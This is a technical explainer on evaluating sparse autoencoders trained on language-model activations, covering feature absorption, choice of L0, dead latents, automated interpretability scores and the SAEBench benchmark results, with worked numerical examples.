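L0 can also fall because a latent has stopped firing where it should. Suppose a language model has one direction, $s$, for words that start with S and a perpendicular direction, $n$, for "snake". The activation for "sofa" is $s$, if we ignore everything else about sofas, and the activation for "snake" is $s + n$. Here are two SAEs that reconstruct both words perfectly:

| Word | Activation | Separate latents | After absorption |
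|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" | $s$ | "starts with S" fires | "starts with S" fires |
| "snake" | $s + n$ | "starts with S" and "snake" both fire | only "snake" fires |

In the second SAE, the "snake" latent's direction is $s + n$ (scaled to length one), so it supplies both parts by itself. The encoder of the "starts with S" latent now has a negative component along $n$, so its score on "snake" is 1 − 1 = 0. The SAE therefore uses one fewer active latent each time "snake" appears. The change also reduces the L1 penalty, since the total activation on "snake" drops from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41.

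*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this failure and proved, for a simplified SAE, that it lowers the training loss whenever a specific feature always occurs together with a general one. The reduction is proportional to how often the specific feature occurs, and in practice it can be tiny. If words starting with S make up 6% of tokens and more specific latents absorb half of them, L0 falls by 0.03, say from 80 to 79.97, but the "starts with S" latent fires on only half of those words instead of all of them.

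The researchers tested the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B for absorption, using the task of naming a word's first letter. They trained a linear probe for each letter and found the latent most closely aligned with each probe. In one SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, a latent appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it detects), was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", a word that the model could spell and the probe classified correctly.

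A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it changed the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from this latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The "short" latent therefore carried the information that the word begins with S.

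To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues counted the words that the probe classified correctly but on which the main latents did not fire and one other latent, partly aligned with the probe, dominated the ablation results. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent still fires weakly. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token.

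No SAE's latents matched the probes. At low L0, latents were usually right when they fired but missed many cases, and at high L0 they caught more cases but fired wrongly more often. Missed cases are more troublesome for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect something like deception, because people usually inspect a latent by reading the text on which it fires most strongly, and that text doesn't include the cases it missed.

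### When L0 is too low

Absorption occurs when one feature implies another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe a broader problem in *Sparse but Wrong*. If L0 is lower than the number of features typically present, an SAE can reconstruct activations better by mixing features that are merely correlated.

Their proof includes an example with two perpendicular features, each of strength 1. The first appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE may use only one latent per token. If that latent represents the first feature alone, it misses the second whenever both are present, and the mean squared error is 0.4. If it points along a mixture of the two, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the squared error is about 0.31 when the first feature is alone and 0.08 when both are present. The mean over all tokens is then about 0.15, so training favours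 the mixed latent.

They saw the same thing in SAEs trained on synthetic data. One experiment used five features, with an average of two active at a time and one correlated with each of the other four. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up a component of the correlated feature. The component was negative when the correlation was negative. They suggest that in a language model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a negative component of Harry Potter because the two topics rarely occur together.

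A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. The wrong dictionary would therefore look better on a plot of reconstruction against L0. Setting L0 too high, at 18, also produced mixed latents, but many of the others were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. The damage from a low L0 was also hard to undo. SAEs that began training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, but those that began at 2 and went up to 11 still had many wrong ones at the end.

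To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how similar the latents' directions are to one another:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert$$

If many latents contain a component of the same frequent feature, their directions become more alike and $c_{dec}$ rises. In the synthetic experiments, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, $c_{dec}$ rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. *k*-sparse probes, tested on more than 100 tasks, also did best at an L0 of roughly 200. Most of the public SAEs they checked had an L0 below 100. Google recommends an L0 of 30 to 60 for its Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, which looks low by this standard, though the estimate of 200 comes from other models.

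The measure is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. On one Gemma layer, the curve was almost flat over a wide range, and it matched probing performance less well at high L0. The measure also requires training a series of SAEs. The researchers tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked on synthetic data but needed a lot of manual tuning on real models.

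There may not be a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. The earlier work on absorption, which used the same language model, found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, though this varied by letter. The figure of 200 may therefore partly reflect the choice of probing tasks.

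*SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, is the closest thing to a follow-up. They trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45 on artificial activations with a true L0 of 34. They again found that L0 trades precision against recall, but no design recovered the features perfectly. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so most features could not have had their own latent at any L0. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor explained variance. A design that chooses its active latents one after another got better reconstructions by exploiting the overlap between features, without learning the features themselves.

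Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite results from other groups in which SAEs with low L0 did worse on practical tasks. These results are consistent with their account but don't show that mixing is the cause. The direct evidence for mixing comes from synthetic data, while the evidence from real models is indirect, such as $c_{dec}$. Together, this is enough evidence that a very low L0 should not count in an SAE's favour, but not enough to set a target L0 for a particular model.

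### Which latents count as dead?

A dead latent is easier to recognise than a mixed one, but researchers count dead latents in different ways. Gao and colleagues used Anthropic's cutoff of 10 million tokens without firing. *SynthSAEBench* counts latents that never fire on its evaluation data. *Sparse but Wrong* identifies latents that have not fired for a set number of training steps, so that the training procedure can try to revive them.

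Sample size matters most for rare concepts. If a latent fires on one token in a million on average and its firings are independent, it has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 1 million tokens, but less than a 0.01% chance of not firing in 10 million. Real firings tend to cluster in a few documents, which makes long gaps between firings more likely than this. The kind of text matters too, since a latent for Korean will look dead on a sample of English. Shares of dead latents are therefore comparable only if they come from similar text and samples of similar size.

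Early large SAEs had a very high share of dead latents. In 2024, Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of these were alive, so 65% were dead. They reduced the share to 7% in their own largest SAE, but that still left about 1.1 million dead latents.

Dead latents tend to stay dead because a latent that doesn't fire contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to change its weights. To counter this, Gao and colleagues set the encoder's initial weights equal to the decoder's, so that each latent starts out responding to its own direction. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. For JumpReLU SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a method from Anthropic that gradually raises a dead latent's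 score by adding a small penalty for the score's distance from the firing threshold.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead changes the sparsity penalty to penalize very active latents more heavily, so that the others are used more. On Pythia 70M, a small model, this method left about 1% of latents dead at an L0 of about 32, compared with nearly 14% for a TopK SAE.

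Adding more latents does not fix the problem of dead latents. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tripled the size of a standard SAE's dictionary at the same L0, and the dead share rose to 89.4%. The larger dictionary had only about a third as many live latents as the original had latents in total.

### What the dead share can and cannot show

A high share of dead latents is a reliable sign of wasted capacity. The developer has spent compute training latents that do nothing, and Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction was substantially worse as a result. It also makes the advertised width misleading. Anthropic's SAE nominally had 34 million latents but effectively had 12 million. The dead count can help diagnose training faults too. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the poor performance of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 mainly to dead latents, not to a basic flaw in the design. A high dead share does not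 mean that the remaining latents are bad.

A low dead share is much weaker evidence, because a latent needs to fire only once in the sample to count as alive. An SAE can have all the faults described above and still have no dead latents. A "starts with S" latent that misses half its words still fires on the other half. Latents that mix correlated features also fire regularly, and a latent that fires on every token always counts as alive.

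The methods for reviving latents don't guarantee good ones either. The auxiliary loss trains dead latents to reduce the remaining error, whether or not each comes to represent a single concept. In the Pythia experiment, the new penalty cut the dead share from nearly 14% to about 1%, but it also made many directions more alike. The 90th percentile of the paper's similarity measure was 0.516, compared with 0.327 for the TopK SAE. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* treats this as an improvement, arguing that groups of related concepts neglected by the TopK SAE now had their own latents. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat greater similarity between directions as a sign that latents are mixing features. Finding out which explanation is right for a given SAE requires examining what the revived latents fire on.

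## What does an automated interpretability score measure?

People can check whether a latent stands for one concept by reading the texts on which it fires, but an SAE can have millions of latents, so researchers use language models to do the reading. This is called automated interpretability, or autointerp. The score measures how well a judging model can use a written description of a latent to tell texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it does not. The score therefore depends on the description, the test texts and the judging model as well as on the latent.

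### From firing examples to a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, using GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. SAEBench adopted a later version, from Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the language model and the SAE on a large body of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each latent fires.
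2. Show an "explainer" model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give a judge model the description and a new set of passages, and ask which of them make the latent fire. In their main tests, the latent fired in 100 passages, spread evenly from its weakest firings to its strongest, and did not fire in another 100.
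4. Compare the judge's answers with the real firings.

For example, one latent fired on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer described it as firing on prepositions and verbs of movement or change, often a return or reversal.

The versions differ mainly in steps 3 and 4. In the 2023 version, called simulation, the judge predicts how strongly the unit fires at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. In the SAEBench version, called detection, the judge only predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

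EleutherAI, the research group behind the detection method, argues that simulation is too lenient on broad descriptions. If a latent fires on "stop" only in certain contexts and the description mentions only "stop", a judge that marks every "stop" can get a high correlation. Detection tests the description on more passages where the latent does not fire. Paulo and colleagues estimated that detection would cost $588 to score 100,000 latents with a Llama model as judge, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

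A weakness of detection is that the judge never has to say which token the latent fires on. A variant called fuzzing addresses this by marking tokens in each passage and asking the judge whether the marks are right. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. Detection therefore agrees with people about as well as simulation does, and its main advantage is lower cost.

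Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the papers use different scales and models. A judge that guesses at random gets about 0 on a correlation but about 0.5 on detection with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages. Smith and colleagues had the judge estimate the strongest firing in each passage and used a rank correlation as the score. Paulo and colleagues found that a larger explainer raised scores and a smaller judge lowered them.

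### What 0.90 means for a rare latent

Suppose a judge, given a description of a latent, recognises 90% of the passages on which the latent fires and correctly rejects 90% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 0.90. In ordinary text, though, the latent might fire on only 0.5% of passages. Out of 100,000 passages, it would fire on 500, and the judge would flag 450 of those. The judge would also wrongly flag 10% of the other 99,500, or 9,950. The latent would therefore fire on only 450 of the 10,400 flagged passages, or about 4%. Paulo and colleagues put the firing rate of a typical SAE latent below 0.01% of contexts, and at that rate fewer than one in 1,000 flagged passages would be correct.

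The same accuracy can also come from very different descriptions. These invented cases all concern a latent that fires on 0.5% of passages:

| Firing passages recognised | Other passages rejected | Accuracy on a balanced test | Share of flagged passages that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 4% |
| 100% | 80% | 0.90 | 2.5% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |
| 100% | 98.5% | 0.99 | 25% |

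The last row could be a latent that fires only on Python code, with the description "computer programming". If 2% of all passages concern programming and a quarter of those contain Python, the latent does not fire on three of every four passages that match the description. The description still scores 0.99, because a randomly chosen passage is rarely about programming. A fairer test would include passages about other programming languages. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-firing examples needs more work.

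How much this matters depends on whether someone is using the latent to infer what a passage contains or using the passage to predict whether the latent will fire. When the latent in the first row fires, its description fits the passage 90% of the time, but when a passage fits the description, the latent fires 4% of the time. Someone who wants to use the latent to detect bribery or deception needs to know how often it fails to fire on cases that fit, which the score does not measure.

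The choice of firing examples can also inflate a score. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from a latent's strongest firings were concise and specific but missed many weaker firings. Descriptions written from the whole range were sometimes too broad. If the test set also contains only strong firings, the narrow descriptions score too high because the weaker firings they miss are not tested.

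### The average hides the busiest latents

An SAE's autointerp score is usually a plain mean over its latents, so a latent that fires on every token counts as much as one that fires on one token in a million. Smith and colleagues showed the problem with an extreme SAE that has $M$ latents for activations with $N$ entries, where $M$ is much larger than $N$. Most of the latents, $M - N$ of them, each fire on one particular pair of words. The remaining $N$ are dense and reconstruct everything else. The mean score is very high because word pairs are easy to describe, even though the dense latents, which do nearly all the reconstruction, are uninterpretable.

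Their remedy is to weight each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $p_i$:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The denominator is L0, and the result is the average score of a latent picked at random from all the firings in a text. The table shows both means for three invented SAEs, the first two of which appeared in the discussion of L0 above.

| SAE | L0 | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
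|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 latents fire on 0.5% of tokens and score 0.90 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 latents fire on every token and score 0.55; 15,960 fire on 0.25% and score 0.90 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 latents fire on every token and score 0.55; 99,000 word-pair latents fire on 0.001% and score 0.95 | 1,001 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

An L0 of 1,001 would reveal the extreme case in the last row. But neither L0 nor the plain mean would distinguish the SAE in the middle row from the first, although half of the middle SAE's firings come from latents whose descriptions are little better than guesses. Random sampling can easily miss such latents. An evaluator who scores 400 latents chosen at random from that SAE will pick, on average, one of the 40 dense ones. Sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire gives a better estimate of the weighted mean.

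The two means also gave different results for real SAEs. On Gemma 2 9B, Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern in the plain means, though Gated and TopK SAEs scored slightly higher. The weighted means fell as L0 rose for nearly every design. The exception was the JumpReLU SAE with the extra penalty on frequent latents, whose weighted mean rose again at high L0, and the team had no good explanation for this. Karvonen and colleagues note that autointerp scores often distinguish poorly between SAE designs, and plain averaging may be one reason.

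Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both means, which seems right because they suit different uses. The weighted mean is better for someone who wants to read whatever is active on a typical prompt. But it gives almost no weight to rare latents, which may matter most to a researcher browsing an SAE for signs of an unusual behaviour.

### Latents that stay silent on similar text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directly whether latents fire when they should. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired and asked it to write 10 new ones with the same properties. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The method uses no written description, so a bad description cannot cause a low score.

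They applied it to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of the 1,347 latents with an autointerp score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. Most readable latents passed, but the usual statistics do not identify the ones that failed. Sensitivity had a correlation of 0.24 with the autointerp score and almost none with firing frequency.

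To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, the researchers mixed 62 that had failed to trigger their latent with real firing examples and unrelated text, and had human annotators rate them blind. The annotators called 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the latent's firing examples, compared with 83% of the real firing examples.

Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found that wider SAEs had higher autointerp scores. A developer who chose the width by autointerp score alone could therefore end up with latents that are easier to describe but less sensitive.

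These averages cover only part of each dictionary because Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing with less surrounding text. This removed 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the results describe common latents that need little context.

The test is also lenient, because the new passages imitate text on which the latent already fires and may never include the cases it misses. A language model shown "snow" and "sofa", for example, might write ten passages without using "short", a word that the "starts with S" latent misses. Text written from descriptions would be a harder test, and in early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made latents less likely to fire on the generated text. Tian and colleagues suspect that some descriptions were too general, as "computer programming" is for a Python latent.

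### Scoring without a description

A low automated interpretability score can mean that the latent is incoherent or just that the explainer described it badly. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the description from the process. A person or a language model sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that doesn't, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time.

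The researchers did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs on a small language model, and averaged 65%. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents similarly on the same task, with a correlation of 0.85, though its scores tended to be lower. Paulo and colleagues had earlier reported weaker agreement between people and description-based scores, but the people and models in their study did somewhat different tasks.

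People's accuracy rose to 78% on the strongest tenth of firings. A latent's weaker firings are harder to interpret, and they differ from the strong ones in more than strength. When four passages came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, a Llama model found the intruder 51% of the time, well above chance. A description based on strong firings may therefore be inaccurate for weak ones, even if the latent seems to have one clear meaning.

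A harder test of descriptions is to replace the latents' real values with values predicted from the descriptions and see whether the language model still works. Paulo and Belrose report that their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results. Descriptions can pass a detection test and still leave out much of what the language model needs.

### Neurons as a comparison

A score of 0.90 is evidence for an SAE only if a baseline that requires less training would score lower. One such baseline is an SAE trained on a language model with random weights. Another is the neurons of the trained language model, which need no additional training.

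In 2024, Paulo and colleagues found that SAE latents scored much higher than neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project, recalls that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. But in 2026 Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

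The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the newer one comes from a modern model, counts poles instead of whole neurons, and depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. But some of the older pessimism probably did come from limitations of the tools. Cammarata gives the example of a *Titanic* neuron that seemed to have unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

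Shone and Dunlap describe a similar case in Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron makes the model more likely to predict "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. An SAE latent can also score low even though its effect is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one that made Gemma 2 9B produce words about reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6 because no simple pattern in the input explained when it fired.

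The best recent neuron results come from a stronger procedure, in which Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. Given the descriptions, a judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage had made a neuron fire or was random text. In the harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron.

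That 95% doesn't show that neurons are more interpretable than the SAE latents scored in 2024 or 2025, because the explainers differ and the neuron work concentrates on strong activations, which are easier to describe in SAEs as well. Random text is also an easy comparison for both neurons and latents. But after the 2026 work, an SAE's developer can no longer assume that neurons would score badly, and should score neurons from the same layer with the same explainer, judge and test passages.

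Even if an SAE's latents and the model's neurons had the same autointerp score, one could still be more useful, because the score doesn't measure how many units someone has to read. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, keeping the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active part of each layer raised the loss only slightly. An SAE with an L0 of 60 gives a reader far fewer descriptions per token, though it covers a different set of activations and its reconstruction also raises the loss. inneratom-ai points out that the figure of 320 comes from a single model and that larger models need more neurons per token. If that trend holds, an SAE on a large model could save a reader a lot of work even with the same score as the neurons.

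## Do better summary statistics go with better benchmark results?

An SAE with better summary statistics often does no better on benchmark tasks, and sometimes does worse. Most of the evidence comes from SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues released in March 2025. The SAEs that reconstruct worst do badly on most of its tasks, but among the others, a higher reconstruction score does not reliably predict better results. Widening the dictionary tends to improve the usual statistics but lower several task scores.

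The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Six are the ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and Matryoshka designs described earlier. The seventh, P-anneal, uses a sparsity penalty that gets closer to a count of active latents as training proceeds. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and they reconstructed a middle layer of either Gemma-2-2B or the much smaller Pythia-160M. The team trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in training data cannot explain differences in their scores.

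### The benchmark tasks

Two of SAEBench's eight measures, loss recovered and the autointerp score, are summary statistics that most developers already report. A third, an unlearning task, tests whether forcing selected latents to negative values whenever they fire can remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The other five test whether an SAE has isolated concepts that the researchers chose and labelled in advance.

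Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can be used to tell if a text has some property, such as whether a short biography describes a nurse. The evaluator averages each latent's activation over each text, finds the latent whose average differs most between biographies of nurses and other biographies, and trains a classifier on that latent alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 tasks about professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. The benchmark also allows two or five latents, but the main results use one.

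The absorption task looks for latents with gaps, such as a "starts with S" latent that does not fire on "short". The evaluator trains a probe for each first letter and measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. For a given word,

$$\text{absorption} = \frac{\text{contribution of other latents}}{\text{contribution of other latents} + \text{contribution of main latents}}$$

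If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 unit on "short" and the "short" latent contributes 3, absorption is 3/4. The final score averages this over all words the probe classifies correctly, and lower is better. Unlike the original test, this version works at every layer and counts cases in which the general latent fires weakly or its contribution is spread across several latents.

RAVEL tests whether someone can change one fact in a language model without disturbing related facts. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while keeping French as the city's language. The evaluator encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the decoded result back into the model. A training procedure chooses which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other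 facts stay the same.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. The evaluator trains it to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. The evaluator then ablates the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and tests the classifier on a balanced set of men and women in both professions:

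$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{ablated} - A_{biased}}{A_{ideal} - A_{biased}}$$

Here $A_{ideal}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If the biased classifier scores 60%, the ideal one scores 95%, and ablation raises the biased one to 74%, SCR is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies a similar idea to several classes, such as attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. The evaluator trains a probe for each profession and ablates the latents most relevant to one profession. The score is the accuracy lost by that profession's probe minus the average accuracy lost by the others. If ablating the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 12 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points on average, TPP is 0.10. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) recommends against using SCR and TPP, so findings that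 rest only on these two deserve less weight.

### Matryoshka SAEs as a counterexample

Matryoshka SAEs did better on tasks than their reconstruction would suggest. At L0 values below 100, they ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered, behind BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. Yet Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at a width of 65,000 and L0 values of 40 to 200: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. In its online summary, the team slightly more cautiously calls them "near best" on sparse probing.

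*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compares a Matryoshka SAE with a BatchTopK SAE of the same size, both at an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70%, compared with 72%), but its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It also used one latent on average to represent a first letter, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. Someone choosing between them by explained variance would have picked the BatchTopK SAE, even though its absorption rate was about ten times as high.

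The nested training explains both results. In this SAE, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to the full 65,536, and the training loss adds up the errors. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent is not. If "starts with S" stopped firing on "short", the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents would lose the information about the first letter, because the "short" latent is not available to supply it. Absorption therefore has less benefit during training than it does in an ordinary SAE. However, the full dictionary reconstructs activations slightly less accurately, and training takes about 50% longer. The size of the reconstruction gap depends on the measure. At higher L0, the language model's loss was about the same with either SAE, but the Matryoshka SAE still explained a little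 less variance.

Because nobody knows Gemma's true features, the Matryoshka SAEs' lead could in principle come from the choice of tasks. *SynthSAEBench* found the same pattern using artificial data whose true features are known. Two-thirds of those features belong to hierarchies, the structure that nested training suits best, but the pattern also held across different hierarchy depths, feature correlations and firing frequencies.

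Matryoshka SAEs, the best-scoring design in SAEBench, have a weakness for which SAEBench has no task. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents for all the features can reduce its error by blending correlated features into one latent, which the paper calls hedging. An SAE with too low an L0 does much the same. Hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, while absorption gets worse as it gets wider. The inner portions of a Matryoshka dictionary are in effect very narrow SAEs, so the design reduces absorption but increases hedging. Reducing the weight of each inner reconstruction to about 0.75 times that of the next larger one gave better results on sparse probing and TPP than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an SAE without nesting.

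### Where reconstruction does and does not help

ReLU SAEs are the best evidence that reconstruction matters, because they had the worst loss recovered and every other design also beat them on absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU SAEs scored best on one-latent probing, and they did about as well as the others on unlearning.

The remaining designs show that a moderate gain in reconstruction may bring little benefit on the tasks. TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Gated and P-anneal SAEs were all designed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity, yet Karvonen and colleagues often found it hard to tell them apart on the tasks. Where they did differ, the design with better reconstruction sometimes did worse. For example, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-anneal SAEs but consistently had more absorption.

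Having many dead latents is a bad summary statistic, but it may have improved some SAEs' results on one benchmark task. In a trial version of the benchmark from December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer designs. After the team improved its training method, the new ReLU SAEs had the most absorption of any design. The team believes the earlier ones scored well because so many of their latents were dead, which made them effectively narrower, and narrower SAEs have less absorption.

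### Why wider dictionaries can do worse

As SAEs grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and autointerp scores generally rose for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. In the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to a million latents, loss recovered and autointerp scores also improved with size on both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, while absorption, SCR and TPP got worse.

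Chanin later ran the evaluations five times each on two Gemma Scope SAEs for the same layer, one with 16,000 latents and one with 65,000. The larger SAE had a higher autointerp score (0.839 vs. 0.820) but scored lower on SCR with 10 latents ablated (0.174 vs. 0.287) and on sparse probing with one latent (0.722 vs. 0.756). This is only one pair of SAEs, but a developer choosing between them by autointerp score alone would have picked the one that did worse on both tasks.

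Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the cause is feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one general latent with several specific ones. A latent for punctuation might split into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new latent is easy to describe, and together they can reconstruct activations more accurately, so the summary statistics improve. But no single latent now represents punctuation in general, so someone who wants to detect or remove it has to find all the specific latents. Matryoshka SAEs can keep the general latent alongside the specific ones, which would explain why increasing their width causes fewer problems.

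A simpler explanation for the fall in SCR is that the test ablates a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider dictionary. Twenty latents are 0.12% of a dictionary of 16,384 but 0.03% of one of 65,536. The team offered this explanation in December 2024. To test it, they compared the two widths again with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents ablated. For most designs the wider SAEs still did worse, and the team concluded that splitting or absorption was probably involved. Matryoshka SAEs improved with width, and so, unexpectedly, did ReLU SAEs, though from very low scores. Splitting does not obviously explain why ReLU SAEs improved.

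This test doesn't fully rule out the simpler explanation, because both SAEs lost the same number of latents at each step, so the wider one always lost a smaller share. Chanin's measurements allow a rough comparison at equal shares:

| Latents ablated | SCR, 16,000 latents | SCR, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.114 |
| 20 | 0.363 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.410 | 0.349 |
| 100 | 0.347 | 0.364 |

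Ablating 5 latents in the smaller SAE and 20 in the larger one removes the same share of each dictionary. The larger SAE then scores higher, 0.263 to 0.215. But when each SAE uses its best number of latents, the smaller one is still ahead, 0.410 to 0.364. For this pair, much of the apparent damage from width comes from ablating the same number of latents in both SAEs. That is compatible with feature splitting, since a concept spread over four times as many latents would take four times as many ablations to remove.

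The practical effect of width therefore depends on how many latents someone is willing to handle. A person who inspects each latent before removing it can manage perhaps 20, and an ordinary wide SAE is a poor choice for that. Width is less of a problem for an automated method that can remove hundreds. The effect also varies by layer. In the December 2024 results, wider dictionaries were always worse at sparse probing in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, but the results in later layers were mixed.

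### Which L0 suits which task?

L0 affects the benchmark scores as much as the autoencoder's design does, and no single L0 value is best for everything. The table shows Karvonen and colleagues' results on Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | L0 that tends to give the best score |
|---|---|
| Autointerp | Low |
| Sparse probing | Often moderate |
| SCR | Moderate, usually 20–200 |
| Loss recovered | High |
| Absorption | High |
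| RAVEL | High, above 400 |
| TPP | High, above 400 |

They recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Reconstruction is worse and absorption is higher below this range, while latents tend to be harder to describe above it. But someone who wants to edit individual facts, as in RAVEL, might do better with an L0 several times higher. They suspect that a low L0 forces an SAE to combine several concepts in one latent, which makes it hard to change one concept without changing others. This does not explain why the best L0 differs so much between SCR and TPP, which are meant to measure similar things.

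Comparing SAEs at a single L0 can mislead because the ranking may reverse at another L0, and the gaps between designs may change size. Matryoshka SAEs lead on many tasks below an L0 of 200 but often not above it, and ReLU SAEs lead on one-latent probing only above 200. On loss recovered, most designs are clearly separated below an L0 of 100 and nearly tied between 100 and 500.

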